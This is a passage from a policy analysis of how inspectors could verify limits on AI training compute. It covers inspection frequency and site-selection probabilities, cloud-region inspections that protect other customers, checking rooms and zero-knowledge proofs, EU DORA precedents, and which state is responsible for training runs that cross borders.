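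If inspectors visit less often, the operator has to hold material longer to keep the chance of detection the same. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated combinations of visit frequency and holding time that would give inspectors about a 50% chance of detecting a diversion at a uranium enrichment plant. The operator would have to hold each cylinder of uranium for 32 days with six visits a year, 20 days with 10 visits, 14 days with 14, and 11 days with 18. They preferred 10 to 14 visits a year as a compromise between the operator's delays and the inspectors' travel.

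Holding times would be much easier for an AI operator than for a uranium plant, which can't use or ship a cylinder while it waits. An AI operator can set aside a copy of a checkpoint and keep using the original. Saving one 14-terabyte checkpoint a day for 90 days takes 1.26 petabytes, or about €22,500 of hard drives at the prices in the gateway proposal. An agreement could therefore set holding times of months instead of weeks.

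Declarations, on the other hand, would have to be far more frequent. Daily records are enough for cylinders that stay on site for weeks, but an operator that declared its workloads once a day could run forbidden work for 23 hours and remove it before filing. The operator's computers would have to file declarations automatically every few minutes.

### How often to visit

Boyer and colleagues also estimate the chance of catching an activity that lasts only part of the year. If it takes up T of T₀ days and inspectors make r visits on random dates, the chance that at least one visit falls during the activity is

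1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r.

In their example, secret enrichment takes 19 of 351 days, and inspectors need 13 visits for a 50% chance that at least one falls on those days. For a 90-day training run, four visits a year would give a 68% chance. But the gigawatt campus described earlier could perform 2 × 10^26 operations in about eleven days. For a run that short, twelve visits a year would give only a 31% chance, and inspectors would need 23 visits to reach 50%.

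Sanborn and Lu describe a disagreement about whether random inspection dates are better than regular ones. Canty and Avenhaus found in 1991 that random visits shorten the average time to detection. In 1992, Sanborn showed that this advantage disappears if the violator can watch the inspectors before acting. Both analyses assumed that missing material stays missing until someone looks. An eleven-day run leaves much less evidence behind, and an operator who knew the inspection dates could fit it between two visits. The case for random dates is therefore stronger for AI.

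### How many sites to enter at once

When sites are linked, inspectors also have to decide how many to enter together. If a run uses m of n sites and inspectors enter k sites at random, the chance that they enter at least one of the run's sites is

1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every inspected site is outside the run. If a run uses three of ten sites, inspectors have a 30% chance of reaching it by entering one site, 71% by entering three and 92% by entering five.

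Inspectors also have to recognize the run. If they have a 50% chance of recognizing it at each site it uses, entering five sites gives them a 59% chance of finding it. The five sites would include all three of the run's sites only 8% of the time, so inspectors would usually need records from other sites to calculate its total computing.

The bigger problem is that the formula holds only if the run stays where it is. If the operator learns the list of sites early enough, it can move the run to sites that aren't on the list. The chance of finding it then falls to almost zero, unless those sites don't have enough room for it.

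Suppose each of the ten campuses has 100 megawatts of chips. The run fills three of them, and the operator can free 40 megawatts at each of the other seven by pausing less important jobs. Inspectors name five campuses, including all three in the run. To keep the run out of the inspected campuses, the operator has to move 300 megawatts of work, but the five remaining campuses have room for only 200. The other 100 megawatts of work must either stop or stay where inspectors are going.

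Each extra campus on the list can increase the work that the operator has to move or reduce the space available for it. The table shows this effect for the example, assuming that the operator can move anything that fits before inspectors enter.

| Campuses named | Chance that the list includes part of the run | Chance that some of the run has nowhere to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 71% | 1% |
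| 5 | 92% | 50% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% |

Entering three campuses is almost useless here, while entering six works nearly as well as it would if the operator couldn't move the run. The number needed depends on how much other work the operator will give up. If it would clear the other seven campuses completely, inspectors would have to enter eight to be sure of finding the run, because the run needs three and only two would be left uninspected.

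An operator that cannot move work to another site can still hide it by pausing that part of the run and resuming after the inspectors leave, losing only a few days. Inspectors would at least have a clue, because thousands of chips would have gone idle just after they named the site, or other customers' jobs would have stopped to make room.

### Arriving everywhere at the same time

Missile treaties give an idea of the staff needed. Under the INF Treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, an ordinary team had up to ten inspectors. Inspecting ten campuses at the same time would take ten full teams, each with its own instruments. Those 100 people would be about as many as the chemical weapons inspectorate has in total, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They also report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while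 senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Recruiting 100 people who understand AI data centers could be harder than paying for their travel.

INF inspectors named the site only after landing in the country. The host then had up to nine hours to get them there, and briefings could take another hour. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar procedure. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, many inspections required at least 16 hours' notice before the team landed, and the team usually had to wait at least four more hours before naming the site.

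Unequal travel times to the campuses create another gap. If the nearest team enters its campus after two hours and the farthest after nine, the operator has seven hours to move work away from the last campus. Inspectors could avoid this by waiting until every team was near its campus and then naming all the sites at once. The teams would also need their own means of communication. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could call their embassy, but only on a telephone that the host provided.

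If the teams can't start together, they should probably secure the network links and any shared storage site before the campuses with the chips, because moving the run requires sending its checkpoint somewhere. Sending one team to each campus in turn would be far too slow. A START team could travel directly from one site to another, but while at a site it couldn't name the next one until at least 18 hours after the inspection began.

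Instruments could monitor sites between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' entry. Boyer and colleagues suggested cameras that the IAEA would switch on when it announced an inspection, to catch anyone removing uranium cylinders before the inspectors got in. An AI agreement could similarly require operators to halt large data transfers from every named campus until the inspection teams were inside, and recorders on the network links could be used to check that they had.

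### Inspections in Iraq and antitrust raids

UN inspectors in Iraq had trouble stopping equipment from leaving sites and getting in without delay. In June 1991, trucks loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment drove away from a military site near Falluja while inspectors were trying to enter. Some inspectors followed and photographed the convoy, although Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In March 1996, Iraq delayed UN teams at five sites for up to 17 hours. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside another site filmed guards burning documents and dumping ash into a river.

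The inspectors in 1991 still got their evidence because moving enrichment equipment required trucks, which they could photograph. They would have had nothing to photograph if the material had been a model checkpoint sent over a cable.

The European Commission has more experience with digital evidence. In antitrust cases, its officials often enter several companies on the same morning, sometimes alongside other authorities. In May 2007, they coordinated with American and British investigators to search makers of marine hose, which carries oil to and from tankers. Commission officials can seal rooms and ask a company to block employees' email accounts, so they don't have to examine everything at once.

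Companies don't always comply. The Commission fined E.ON Energie, a German energy company, €38 million in 2008 over a broken seal. In 2012, it fined the Czech group EPH €2.5 million for failing to keep an email account blocked and for diverting incoming messages. EU law lets the Commission fine companies up to 1% of their annual turnover for such violations. Treaty inspectors have no comparable power over a government, so an AI agreement would have to treat breaking a transfer freeze as a violation, whatever the inspectors found afterward.

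### Quotas

Arms treaties limit how many inspections a country must accept, and some also limit how many can take place at once. The INF protocol allowed ten simultaneous inspections during the baseline, the first check of each side's declared missiles. For later short-notice visits, each side could inspect only one active base and one former base at a time. The quota for these visits was 20 a year for the first three years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Baseline checks and visits to watch missiles being destroyed didn't count toward the quota, which helps explain why the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives a total of more than 230 inspections in the first year.

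START I had separate quotas for different kinds of inspection. Each side could make ten visits a year to count the warheads on missiles, with no more than two at any one base, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For many ordinary chemical plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention limits each country's routine inspections to three a year plus 5% of the country's declared plant sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight a year. The convention sets no numerical limit on challenge inspections.

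Nuclear safeguards agreements limit inspector-days rather than visits. The maximum for a reactor is 50 a year, which could mean five one-day visits by ten inspectors or 25 by two. This type of limit suits linked sites better, because inspectors can be at several sites at once without using up a quota of visits.

If the number of visits is limited, inspectors must choose between many small inspections and a few large ones. Suppose an AI agreement allowed 20 site visits a year, and a 90-day run used three of the ten campuses. If the run couldn't move, inspectors would have about a 79% chance of reaching it with 20 separate visits on random dates, and a 56% chance with three joint visits to six campuses each. But if the operator could move the run as in the table above, the separate visits would achieve nothing, while the joint visits would still have a 56% chance of leaving part of the run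 with nowhere to move.

The drafters could count a joint visit to linked campuses as a single inspection. The host government would probably object that a rival could then disrupt ten campuses while using only one inspection. A separate, smaller quota for joint visits, perhaps two or three a year, seems a reasonable compromise.

### Comparing three designs

Inspectors could enter all ten campuses at the same time, visit a few at random and check them against earlier commitments, or station monitors at every campus. The table compares these designs, assuming that each visit takes a team of ten people three days, including travel, and that keeping one monitor on duty around the clock takes five people.

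| Design | Coverage of a 90-day run | Inspector-days a year | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten campuses, four times a year | 68% chance that a visit falls during the run | 1,200 | High, but on only a few days |
| Three random campuses every month, with prior commitments | 99% chance of choosing a site with false records, if the operator must keep records for 90 days | 1,080 | Low, with frequent small visits |
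| Monitors at all ten campuses | Continuous | 18,250 | Low each day, but permanent |

For comparison, the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016) lists 13,248 days in the field worldwide that year, including travel and rest. Inspectors made 2,805 visits in that time and used the broader access rights in the Additional Protocol for only 64 of them. The agency's workload has since grown to more than 3,000 field activities a year at over 1,300 locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

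Entering every campus at once is the most thorough way to investigate a specific suspicion. The operator then has no other declared campus to move the run to, but can still pause it. The disruption needn't be severe if inspectors follow the INF rules, which barred interference with work at the site and limited most visits to 24 hours, with a possible eight-hour extension. A freeze on large transfers would be more disruptive for a cloud company that constantly moves jobs between campuses.

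Random visits are better for routine checks. They cost about the same, and the operator gains little by moving the run after the announcement, because inspectors can still check the records it filed for the previous weeks. However, the 99% figure accounts only for the choice of site. If inspectors recognized false records half the time, the chance of detection would be about 93%. It could be far lower against an operator with a convincing cover story, because re-running large training jobs is still unproven as a check.

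Permanent monitors remove the problem of notice. Even at $500,000 each, fifty would cost about $25 million a year, far less than the billions that ten such campuses cost. The host's fear of spying is probably a greater obstacle than the expense. Monitors in the building also can't see what the chips are calculating. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor continuous monitoring by instruments, backed up by inspections. They found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

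A sensible approach would combine instruments and frequent declarations at every linked campus, random visits to check them, and a small quota of joint entries when the records suggest a shared run. It would still fail if the operator had 300 megawatts free at an eleventh, undeclared campus, because the operator could move the whole run there before inspectors entered the other ten.

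## Inspecting a shared cloud region without exposing other customers

The linked campuses in the earlier examples each had a single operator, and any chip in them could have been part of the suspected run. In a cloud region, thousands of customers may rent machines in the same buildings, and most have nothing to do with the suspected run. A boundary around a building includes too many customers and can still miss part of the run. Inspectors would do better to start with the suspected customer's account and find the chips it used, but they would have to rely on the cloud company's records unless they can check them.

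### How customers share the buildings

Cloud companies use mainly software to separate tenants, the customers who share their hardware. Each tenant gets a virtual network, which lets its machines reach one another but not other tenants' machines, although everyone's data travels over the same cables. A number attached to each packet shows which network the packet belongs to. In VXLAN, a common standard, this number has 24 bits, enough for about 16.8 million networks.

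Tenants usually share storage too. The storage system cuts files into pieces and spreads them over many drives, so a single drive may hold pieces from hundreds of customers. An inspector who seized a drive would have a lot of other customers' data and probably only fragments of the suspect's.

Customers running large training jobs normally rent whole servers, while small customers may rent one GPU or part of one. An operator can divide an Nvidia H100 into up to seven isolated slices. Customers who send prompts to a finished model share hardware even more closely, because the same chips may process many customers' prompts in one batch.

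The cloud company's scheduler can place one job on free machines in several buildings if the network between them is fast enough, and it may move the job later.

Suppose a region has 2,000 customers and five buildings with 10,000 recent chips each. Inspectors suspect one customer of using 13,000 chips for 90 days, enough for a run of 10^26 operations. The scheduler has placed the job on 4,000 chips in building A, 6,000 in building B and 3,000 in building C. Inspectors who enter only building B gain access to 4,000 chips that other customers are using and still miss 54% of the run. If they enter all five buildings, they can reach the whole run, but 37,000 of the 50,000 chips are not part of it.

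### What inspectors need and what should stay hidden

| Question | Where inspectors can find the answer | What else they might see |
|---|---|---|
| Which account ran the job? | Billing records | Other customers' names and spending |
| How many chips did it use, and in which buildings? | Scheduler log | Other customers' jobs |
| How long did it run? | Scheduler log and invoices | When other customers are busy |
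| Was it training or serving a model? | Power readings, or a re-run of part of the job | Model weights, prompts and personal data |

Inspectors can learn which account ran a job, how many chips it used and how long it ran without reading any prompts. Power readings can help distinguish training from serving, as the earlier tests showed, but confirming what the chips computed usually requires the model and its data. Inspectors don't need to know who the other customers are, and a list of which ministries and defense companies use a region would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

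### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection's purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

A cloud company could similarly cover labels and screens and let inspectors choose racks at random. The inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers and follow cables without seeing any customer's data. But logging off the computers makes more sense at a chemical plant, where much of the evidence is in tanks and pipes. In a data center, inspectors would have to watch an employee search the scheduler log for one account and trust the company's software to show the true results.

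They could partly test those results by asking the company to pause the account's job for a minute. Power use should fall at the racks on the list. But any racks the company left off the list could keep working, so the test can't show that the list is complete.

### Billing and scheduler records

Billing records are harder to falsify than scheduler logs because the customer and its bank have records of the same payments. The 13,000-chip run would cost about $110 million at the price assumed earlier, and a payment that large is difficult to leave out of two companies' accounts. But an invoice may cover reserved chips that sat idle, and there are no invoices for the cloud company's own training runs.

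The company could replace each customer's name with a code, and inspectors would add up the chip-hours for each code across all five buildings. At 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 2.8 million chip-hours. The whole region has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, so at most 38 customers could have used that many, and at most three could have reached 10^26 operations. Inspectors would need to ask about no more than those 38 customers, and the other 1,962 or more could stay anonymous.

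A customer could avoid this check by dividing the 10^26 run among eleven accounts. The accounts' machines would still have to exchange data, so the company would usually have to connect their virtual networks. An agreement could require the company to combine accounts that share a payer or have connected networks before it calculates the totals. This rule would miss accounts with different payers that exchanged data through ordinary cloud storage, as the participants in Covenant-72B did.

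Inspectors mainly have to trust the cloud company, which could invent customers to explain hidden work. An independent auditor could limit this risk by checking payments for randomly chosen customer codes without telling inspectors the customers' names. The log commitments described earlier would also help.

### Hardware-protected computing

Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts a job's data so that even the cloud company can't read it. These chips also sign a statement identifying the software they are running.

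*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware issue signed receipts for workloads. A receipt could show, for example, that a deployed model had passed a required evaluation. An operator could also combine receipts to show what its chips had not done. For example, a company that runs scientific simulations could prove that its chips did no AI work in a given month, without revealing what it simulated. As with compute accounting, the receipts would have to cover all of the chips' time.

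With this method, inspectors have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Baker and colleagues think security features in the chip offer the most insight into its use, but they warn of untrusted suppliers and say insecure chips may need replacing. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who hid a malicious function in a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon. The change left the circuit layout intact and was barely detectable even with an electron microscope.

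Chinese inspectors would thus have to trust an American company's chips, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. Confidential computing alone would therefore work poorly between rival states, though it could work well for a national regulator or between allies. As with tapped links, inspectors also couldn't re-run work that the cloud company can't decrypt.

### An isolated checking room

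The sealed computers that re-run sampled work in Cankaya's plan for network taps would stand in an isolated room. They would form at least three small groups, each from different suppliers. The operator trusts one group, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. Three server racks might be enough. A check would work as follows:

1. The inspectors send in the fingerprints of the traffic they want to check over a one-way link.
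2. The operator supplies the original data, and optical splitters give every group the same copy.
3. Each group compares the data with the fingerprints, re-runs the work and checks it against the rules.
4. The groups compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
5. Both sides receive the same short answer, such as the fingerprints of any data that broke the rules.

Each side would build a small, simple computer to control its own check. This computer would send the heavy calculations to an ordinary AI server without revealing the result the operator had claimed, so a compromised server could not copy that result.

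Inspectors would learn whether the records were accurate and the work was permitted, but they wouldn't see the weights or prompts. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, though both would still depend on the splitters, one-way links, walls and guards, which are much easier to examine than a chip.

A shared region makes the room harder to use. The network taps don't separate traffic by tenant when they fingerprint it, so one sample may contain several customers' data, all of which would have to enter the room. Batches of prompts could cause the same problem. Cankaya says exact re-running requires either the batch size or the complete original batch. An agreement should require the batch size, which is a single number, so other customers' prompts can stay out.

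The room could also leak secrets through faults. If one group deliberately gives a wrong result, the answer can't leave, and inspectors outside can interpret the failure as a signal. Each failure can carry one bit, so at one fault a day, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in less than nine months. Cankaya therefore wants an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if the equipment exceeds it.

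Nuclear researchers have built simpler versions of this idea. A system called CIVET analyzes radiation measurements from a warhead and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no result. It is a good precedent for releasing a conclusion without revealing the evidence, but re-running a language model takes far more complicated machines. No one is known to have built a complete checking room for AI.

The parties would also have to decide where to put the rooms. A room in every data center keeps customers' data on site but gives the operator more places to guard. A shared room is easier to guard but needs a secure way to bring the data in. Harack and colleagues' proposal for a jointly verified data center is closer to a shared room.

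### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method in which an AI company publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, then sends each answer with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the proof is the same size for any model.

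Such proofs are possible partly because checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying a 2,048 × 5,120 table by a 5,120 × 5,120 table takes about 54 billion multiplications. The two tables have about 37 million entries in total, and with this method the number of conditions in the proof grows in proportion to that number.

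For an inspection, the customer's prompt and the model's answer would also have to be secret inputs. The proof would show that they match a fingerprint from the network tap and that an approved model produced the answer. Inspectors would have to trust the mathematics and their own checking software, but not the operator's computers. They would usually learn the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, because most current systems build this into the proof.

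The main obstacle is how long proofs take to create. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The pass itself would take about 0.4 seconds at 40% of the chip's peak speed, so the proof takes roughly 2,000 times as long.

Random sampling makes this cost more manageable. One GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 GPUs can produce about 11,000. If inspectors check n random requests and find no violation, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, a violation rate above

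p ≈ 3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 10,800 ≈ 0.028%.

Cankaya published this estimate in 2026 for a group of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. The 100 GPUs creating proofs are only 0.05% of that number, and they check about one request in 1.6 million. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The model has 13 billion parameters, and each proof takes as long as in the zkLLM test.
- One pass through the model is enough to check a whole request and its answer.
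- The operator has committed to a complete list of requests before inspectors choose the sample.
- Every violation in the sample fails the check, and no honest request does.

Even if all of these hold, 0.028% of 17 billion is about 4.8 million requests a day. In a shared region, one customer could be responsible for all the violations. If that customer sent 0.01% of the requests and every one broke the rules, the daily sample would miss all of them about a third of the time. Inspectors who already suspect an account should sample that account separately. With 3,000 proofs, which 28 GPUs could produce in a day, they could rule out violations in more than 0.1% of the account's requests.

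Proofs for larger models need more GPUs. Cankaya assumes that proof time grows with the square root of model size, as in the zkLLM tests, so a 1.3-trillion-parameter model would need 1,000 GPUs for the same number of proofs. If proof time grew in direct proportion to model size, the model would need 10,000 GPUs, or 5% of the total. The tests stopped at 13 billion parameters, so the estimate for larger models is much less certain.

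*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces proof times from minutes to milliseconds by checking samples of the calculation. This gives statistical evidence rather than a full cryptographic proof. The paper also describes a way to find the correct answer when two competing servers disagree. The number of rounds this takes grows only logarithmically with the length of the calculation, so a million steps might take about 20 rounds. The same approach could help settle disagreements in a checking room.

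The sampling figures don't apply to a hidden training run, because it may involve no customer requests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the proofs into one certificate for the run. Another type of proof takes less computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But it shows only that the finished model performs as claimed on inputs chosen by an auditor, not how much computing the training took, so it couldn't verify a compute limit.

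### Cloud inspections in financial regulation

EU financial supervisors already have the right to inspect some cloud companies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms depend on. Supervisors can designate a technology provider as critical and assign it a Lead Overseer. The European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022) allows the Lead Overseer to enter "any business premises, land or property" of the provider.

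Inspectors have broader power to enter places than to examine what is in them. Article 39 covers systems, networks, devices and data that provide or contribute to services for financial firms, according to ISO Docs' *Article 39, Inspections, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*. Inspectors must carry a written authorization that states the subject and purpose of the visit, and a provider that refuses an inspection can face repeated penalty payments. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors enter every building in a region but examine only the records and machines connected with the suspected account.

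Article 30 of DORA also requires contracts for critical or important services to give the financial firms that buy them rights of access, inspection and audit. If an audit would affect other clients' rights, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance. The European Commission's detailed rules allow pooled audits, in which several customers send one team and share its findings. This reduces the number of outsiders who enter a data center, and governments could similarly send one joint team to a cloud region.

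The three EU financial supervisors designated 19 providers in November 2025 and had set up examination teams by the end of that year, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors planned their first examinations for 2026, according to their *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (2025). No on-site inspection under Article 39 is publicly known as of early December 2026, though the supervisors may have carried some out without announcing them.

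Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for the same rules in the future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The officials gave no timetable, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the current list.

DORA is good evidence that a government can write inspection rights for shared clouds into law. It is much weaker evidence that inspectors could find a hidden training run, because it is meant to keep financial services running, and providers have little reason to hide whole workloads from its supervisors. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the supervisors' power over American cloud companies could also be limited.

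### Contracts and privacy law

A cloud company could object that its contracts and privacy law forbid it from showing customers' data to inspectors. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company processing personal data for a customer may generally do so only on the customer's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when cloud companies may disclose the contents of customers' communications.

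Governments could address this by passing national laws that authorize the inspections and require cloud contracts to mention them, much as DORA does for audits. The laws should still limit inspectors to the data they need. Recording chip-hours under coded names would be fairly easy to justify, but copying customers' prompts would not. Re-running prompts in a checking room reduces the exposure but still uses customers' data, so the legal question remains.

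### False alarms

In a shared region, a false alarm can expose an innocent customer. Suppose a test flags 90% of violators but also flags 1% of lawful customers. If one of the region's 2,000 customers is breaking the rules, the test will probably flag that customer, along with about 20 lawful ones. Inspectors who immediately learned the names of everyone flagged would mostly be investigating innocent companies.

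First limiting the test to the 38 or fewer customers who used enough computing for a violation would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.4. Adding a second, independent test with the same error rates would reduce that to 0.004, but would also lower the chance of catching the violator from 90% to 81%. Real tests may not be independent, because a lawful customer with unusual work could trigger both.

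The agreement should therefore reveal information in stages, starting with the coded usage totals. Inspectors would learn a customer's name only if a re-run in the checking room also failed. Cankaya also wants disclosure to escalate in stages, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. A commenter on the proposal replied that the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any such procedure can establish. The commenter is right that staging can't make a poor detector accurate, but it does limit how many innocent customers a mistake exposes.

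### Espionage by inspectors

The host government might also suspect that inspectors are spies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. A cloud region would be an even more attractive target, since one building may hold the data of banks, hospitals and government agencies.

Cankaya suggests that the host could require inspection teams to include people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The host could also supply the cameras and laptops, or keep any equipment that inspectors bring. Confidentiality rules can help where governments already trust each other's courts. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, says that EU supervisors checked that British secrecy law, including its penalties for leaks, was equivalent to their own before they agreed to cooperate with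 their British counterparts on DORA. A similar check would do little to reassure either government in an agreement between the United States and China.

For rival states, the better protection is to give inspectors less data that they could steal. Inspectors who receive only chip counts and coded usage totals can't leak a prompt or a model. The checking room is riskier because the inspectors' own computers would handle secret data inside it, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that risk, so they may eventually be worth the extra computation for the most sensitive customers.

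## Training runs that cross national borders

Even with complete records from a cloud company, inspectors need permission to enter each building, and normally only the government of the territory where the building is located can give it. If a training run uses buildings in several countries, an agreement has to settle which government must declare the run, which must admit inspectors, and which is responsible for a violation. No known AI agreement does this, although runs such as INTELLECT-1 have already used chips in several countries.

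Suppose states A, B and C have joined an agreement that limits any training run to 2 × 10^26 operations. State D has joined no agreement. A company from A trains a trillion-parameter model on 40,000 chips at a campus in B and 40,000 at a campus in C, all as fast as those in the earlier three-campus example. Its engineers control the scheduler from A, and the run saves its checkpoints at a storage site in D. A cloud company based in B operates both campuses. It owns the chips in B but leases the chips in C from an investment fund based in D.

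The whole run reaches about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and exceeds the limit, but B and C each see a campus that complies. A has the people who control the run but few AI chips, and D has only files.

### Five possible links to a state

| Link | State it points to | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | B and C for the chips, A for the scheduler, D for the checkpoints | The total across borders, and anything in D |
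| Data-center operator's nationality | B | A run divided among operators from different countries |
| Ownership of the chips | B for one half, D for the other | The half that the fund in D owns |
| Control of the workload | A | A run whose engineers work from D |
| Customer's nationality | A | A customer that rents through a foreign company |

Territory is the easiest link to prove, and it gives a government the practical power to enter a site. B can send its own police to the campus on its land, but not into C.

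Because the cloud company is from B, B can order it to add up the chip-hours in its records for both campuses, which would expose the violation. This stops working if the company from A rents its second campus from a different operator.

Ownership is the weakest of the five links. A fund that leases out chips may know nothing about how they are used, and it can sell them to another fund without anyone moving them.

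Control of the workload best identifies who is to blame, because the engineers in A can start the run, stop it and copy its results. But control is easy to move, since an engineer needs only a laptop and a password to run the scheduler from D. Inspectors would therefore need login records to show where the decisions were made.

The customer's nationality is easier to trace through contracts and payments. But a government has to find out who owns any subsidiaries involved, and a secret state project may have no customer at all.

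No single link is enough to answer all three questions. The most workable division of duties is for A to declare the run and be accountable for it, since A has authority over the company that controls the run. B and C would report the chip-hours on their territory and admit inspectors. Existing treaties support parts of this division, but their wording would need to change.

### Host states under the Chemical Weapons Convention

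Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state subject to an inspection can differ from the state where the inspection takes place. *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which sets out the convention's inspection procedures, defines a Host State as the state on whose territory another member's inspectable facilities lie. The "inspected State Party" can be either the state where the site is located or the state whose facility is in a Host State.

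Under the text published by the OPCW, which carries out the convention, the inspected state exercises the rights and fulfills the obligations of the inspection, while the Host State must facilitate it and provide the necessary support. The OPCW notifies both states at the same time, and the inspected state has one hour to acknowledge the notice. Countries that inspectors must cross on the way have to let them through.

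This probably wouldn't suit the example, because the campuses in B and C are unlikely to count as A's facilities. The definition refers to facilities of another state, which fits a military depot abroad much better than chips that a private company rents. Under the ordinary rule, B and C would each be the inspected state for the campus on their own land, and A would have no duty at either campus. To change that, an AI agreement would have to count a run controlled by a state's company as that state's run.

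Other parts of the convention apply more widely. A member must destroy chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses", as well as those in any place under its jurisdiction or control, according to the treaty text in Latvijas Vēstnesis, Latvia's official gazette. Each member must also extend its criminal law to banned activities by its nationals anywhere in the world. A similar rule for AI would let A prosecute its engineers even if they moved to D. The convention's rule covers only individuals, so an AI agreement should add companies.

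If a member's facility is in a non-member country such as D, the convention requires the member to take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in. If it fails, it must show that it took them. A could therefore comply even if inspectors never saw the checkpoints in D.

An AI agreement could demand more, because a checkpoint is easier to move than a chemical plant. State A could order its company to copy the 14-terabyte checkpoint to a member state, which takes about six hours at 5 Gbit/s. Inspectors would need an earlier cryptographic commitment to verify that they had received the right file.

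### The nuclear formula

Nuclear safeguards cover peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory and those "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere", in wording quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

In the example, territory would bring in B and C, and jurisdiction over the company would bring in A, so the formula leaves a smaller gap than any single link. The phrase "its control" is uncertain because it refers to the state, and A could argue that it doesn't control a private company's scheduler. An AI version should therefore mention people and companies under the state's jurisdiction.

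When a training run crosses national borders, it can be unclear which state is responsible. Nuclear agreements settle this for shipments by keeping the exporting state responsible until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. A model checkpoint needs a different rule because the sender keeps the original. Each state should be responsible for the copies it holds, and sending a copy to another state shouldn't end anyone's duties.

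Broad wording also has little effect without declarations, because inspectors without an Additional Protocol can in practice visit only what the government has declared. If none of the three members declared the run, the formula would make all of them responsible for it, but inspectors wouldn't know about it.

### Soviet inspectors at American bases in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the best precedent for a country admitting inspectors under an agreement it has not joined. Only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties, but the treaty allowed each to inspect the other's missile bases in third countries, including American bases in Western Europe. Neither superpower could promise this access without the host countries' consent.

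Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom therefore signed a separate agreement with the United States on December 11, 1987, three days after the treaty, accepting Soviet inspections of the American sites on their territory. East Germany and Czechoslovakia made a corresponding arrangement for Soviet missiles.

The five European host countries consented to inspections in advance, so they didn't have to debate each visit while inspectors waited. The United States remained the inspected party and had to answer Soviet complaints. In the example, A would take the role of the United States, and B and C would take the role of the host countries.

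The comparison is weaker in two respects. The American armed forces owned and controlled the missiles, while the run in the example involves a customer, an operator and two owners. Inspectors under the treaty also worked from a list of known bases, but a training run can move to an unlisted building within minutes. B and C would therefore have to consent to inspections at any data center above an agreed size.

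Ownership also complicated US-Soviet missile negotiations in 1987. West Germany owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, but the United States held their nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to include the missiles, and the United States replied that a two-party treaty couldn't cover another country's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the dispute that August by promising to dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had carried out their agreement. Drafters of an AI agreement shouldn't count on a similar concession and would do better to specify beforehand who is responsible for chips that a company from one country owns and a company from another controls.

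### How far a search in one building can reach

Inspectors in the company's office in A might not need to travel to see some of the evidence. An engineer can use the scheduler to open the job logs in B and C and read the checkpoints in D. The legal question is whether inspectors may require the engineer to do this.

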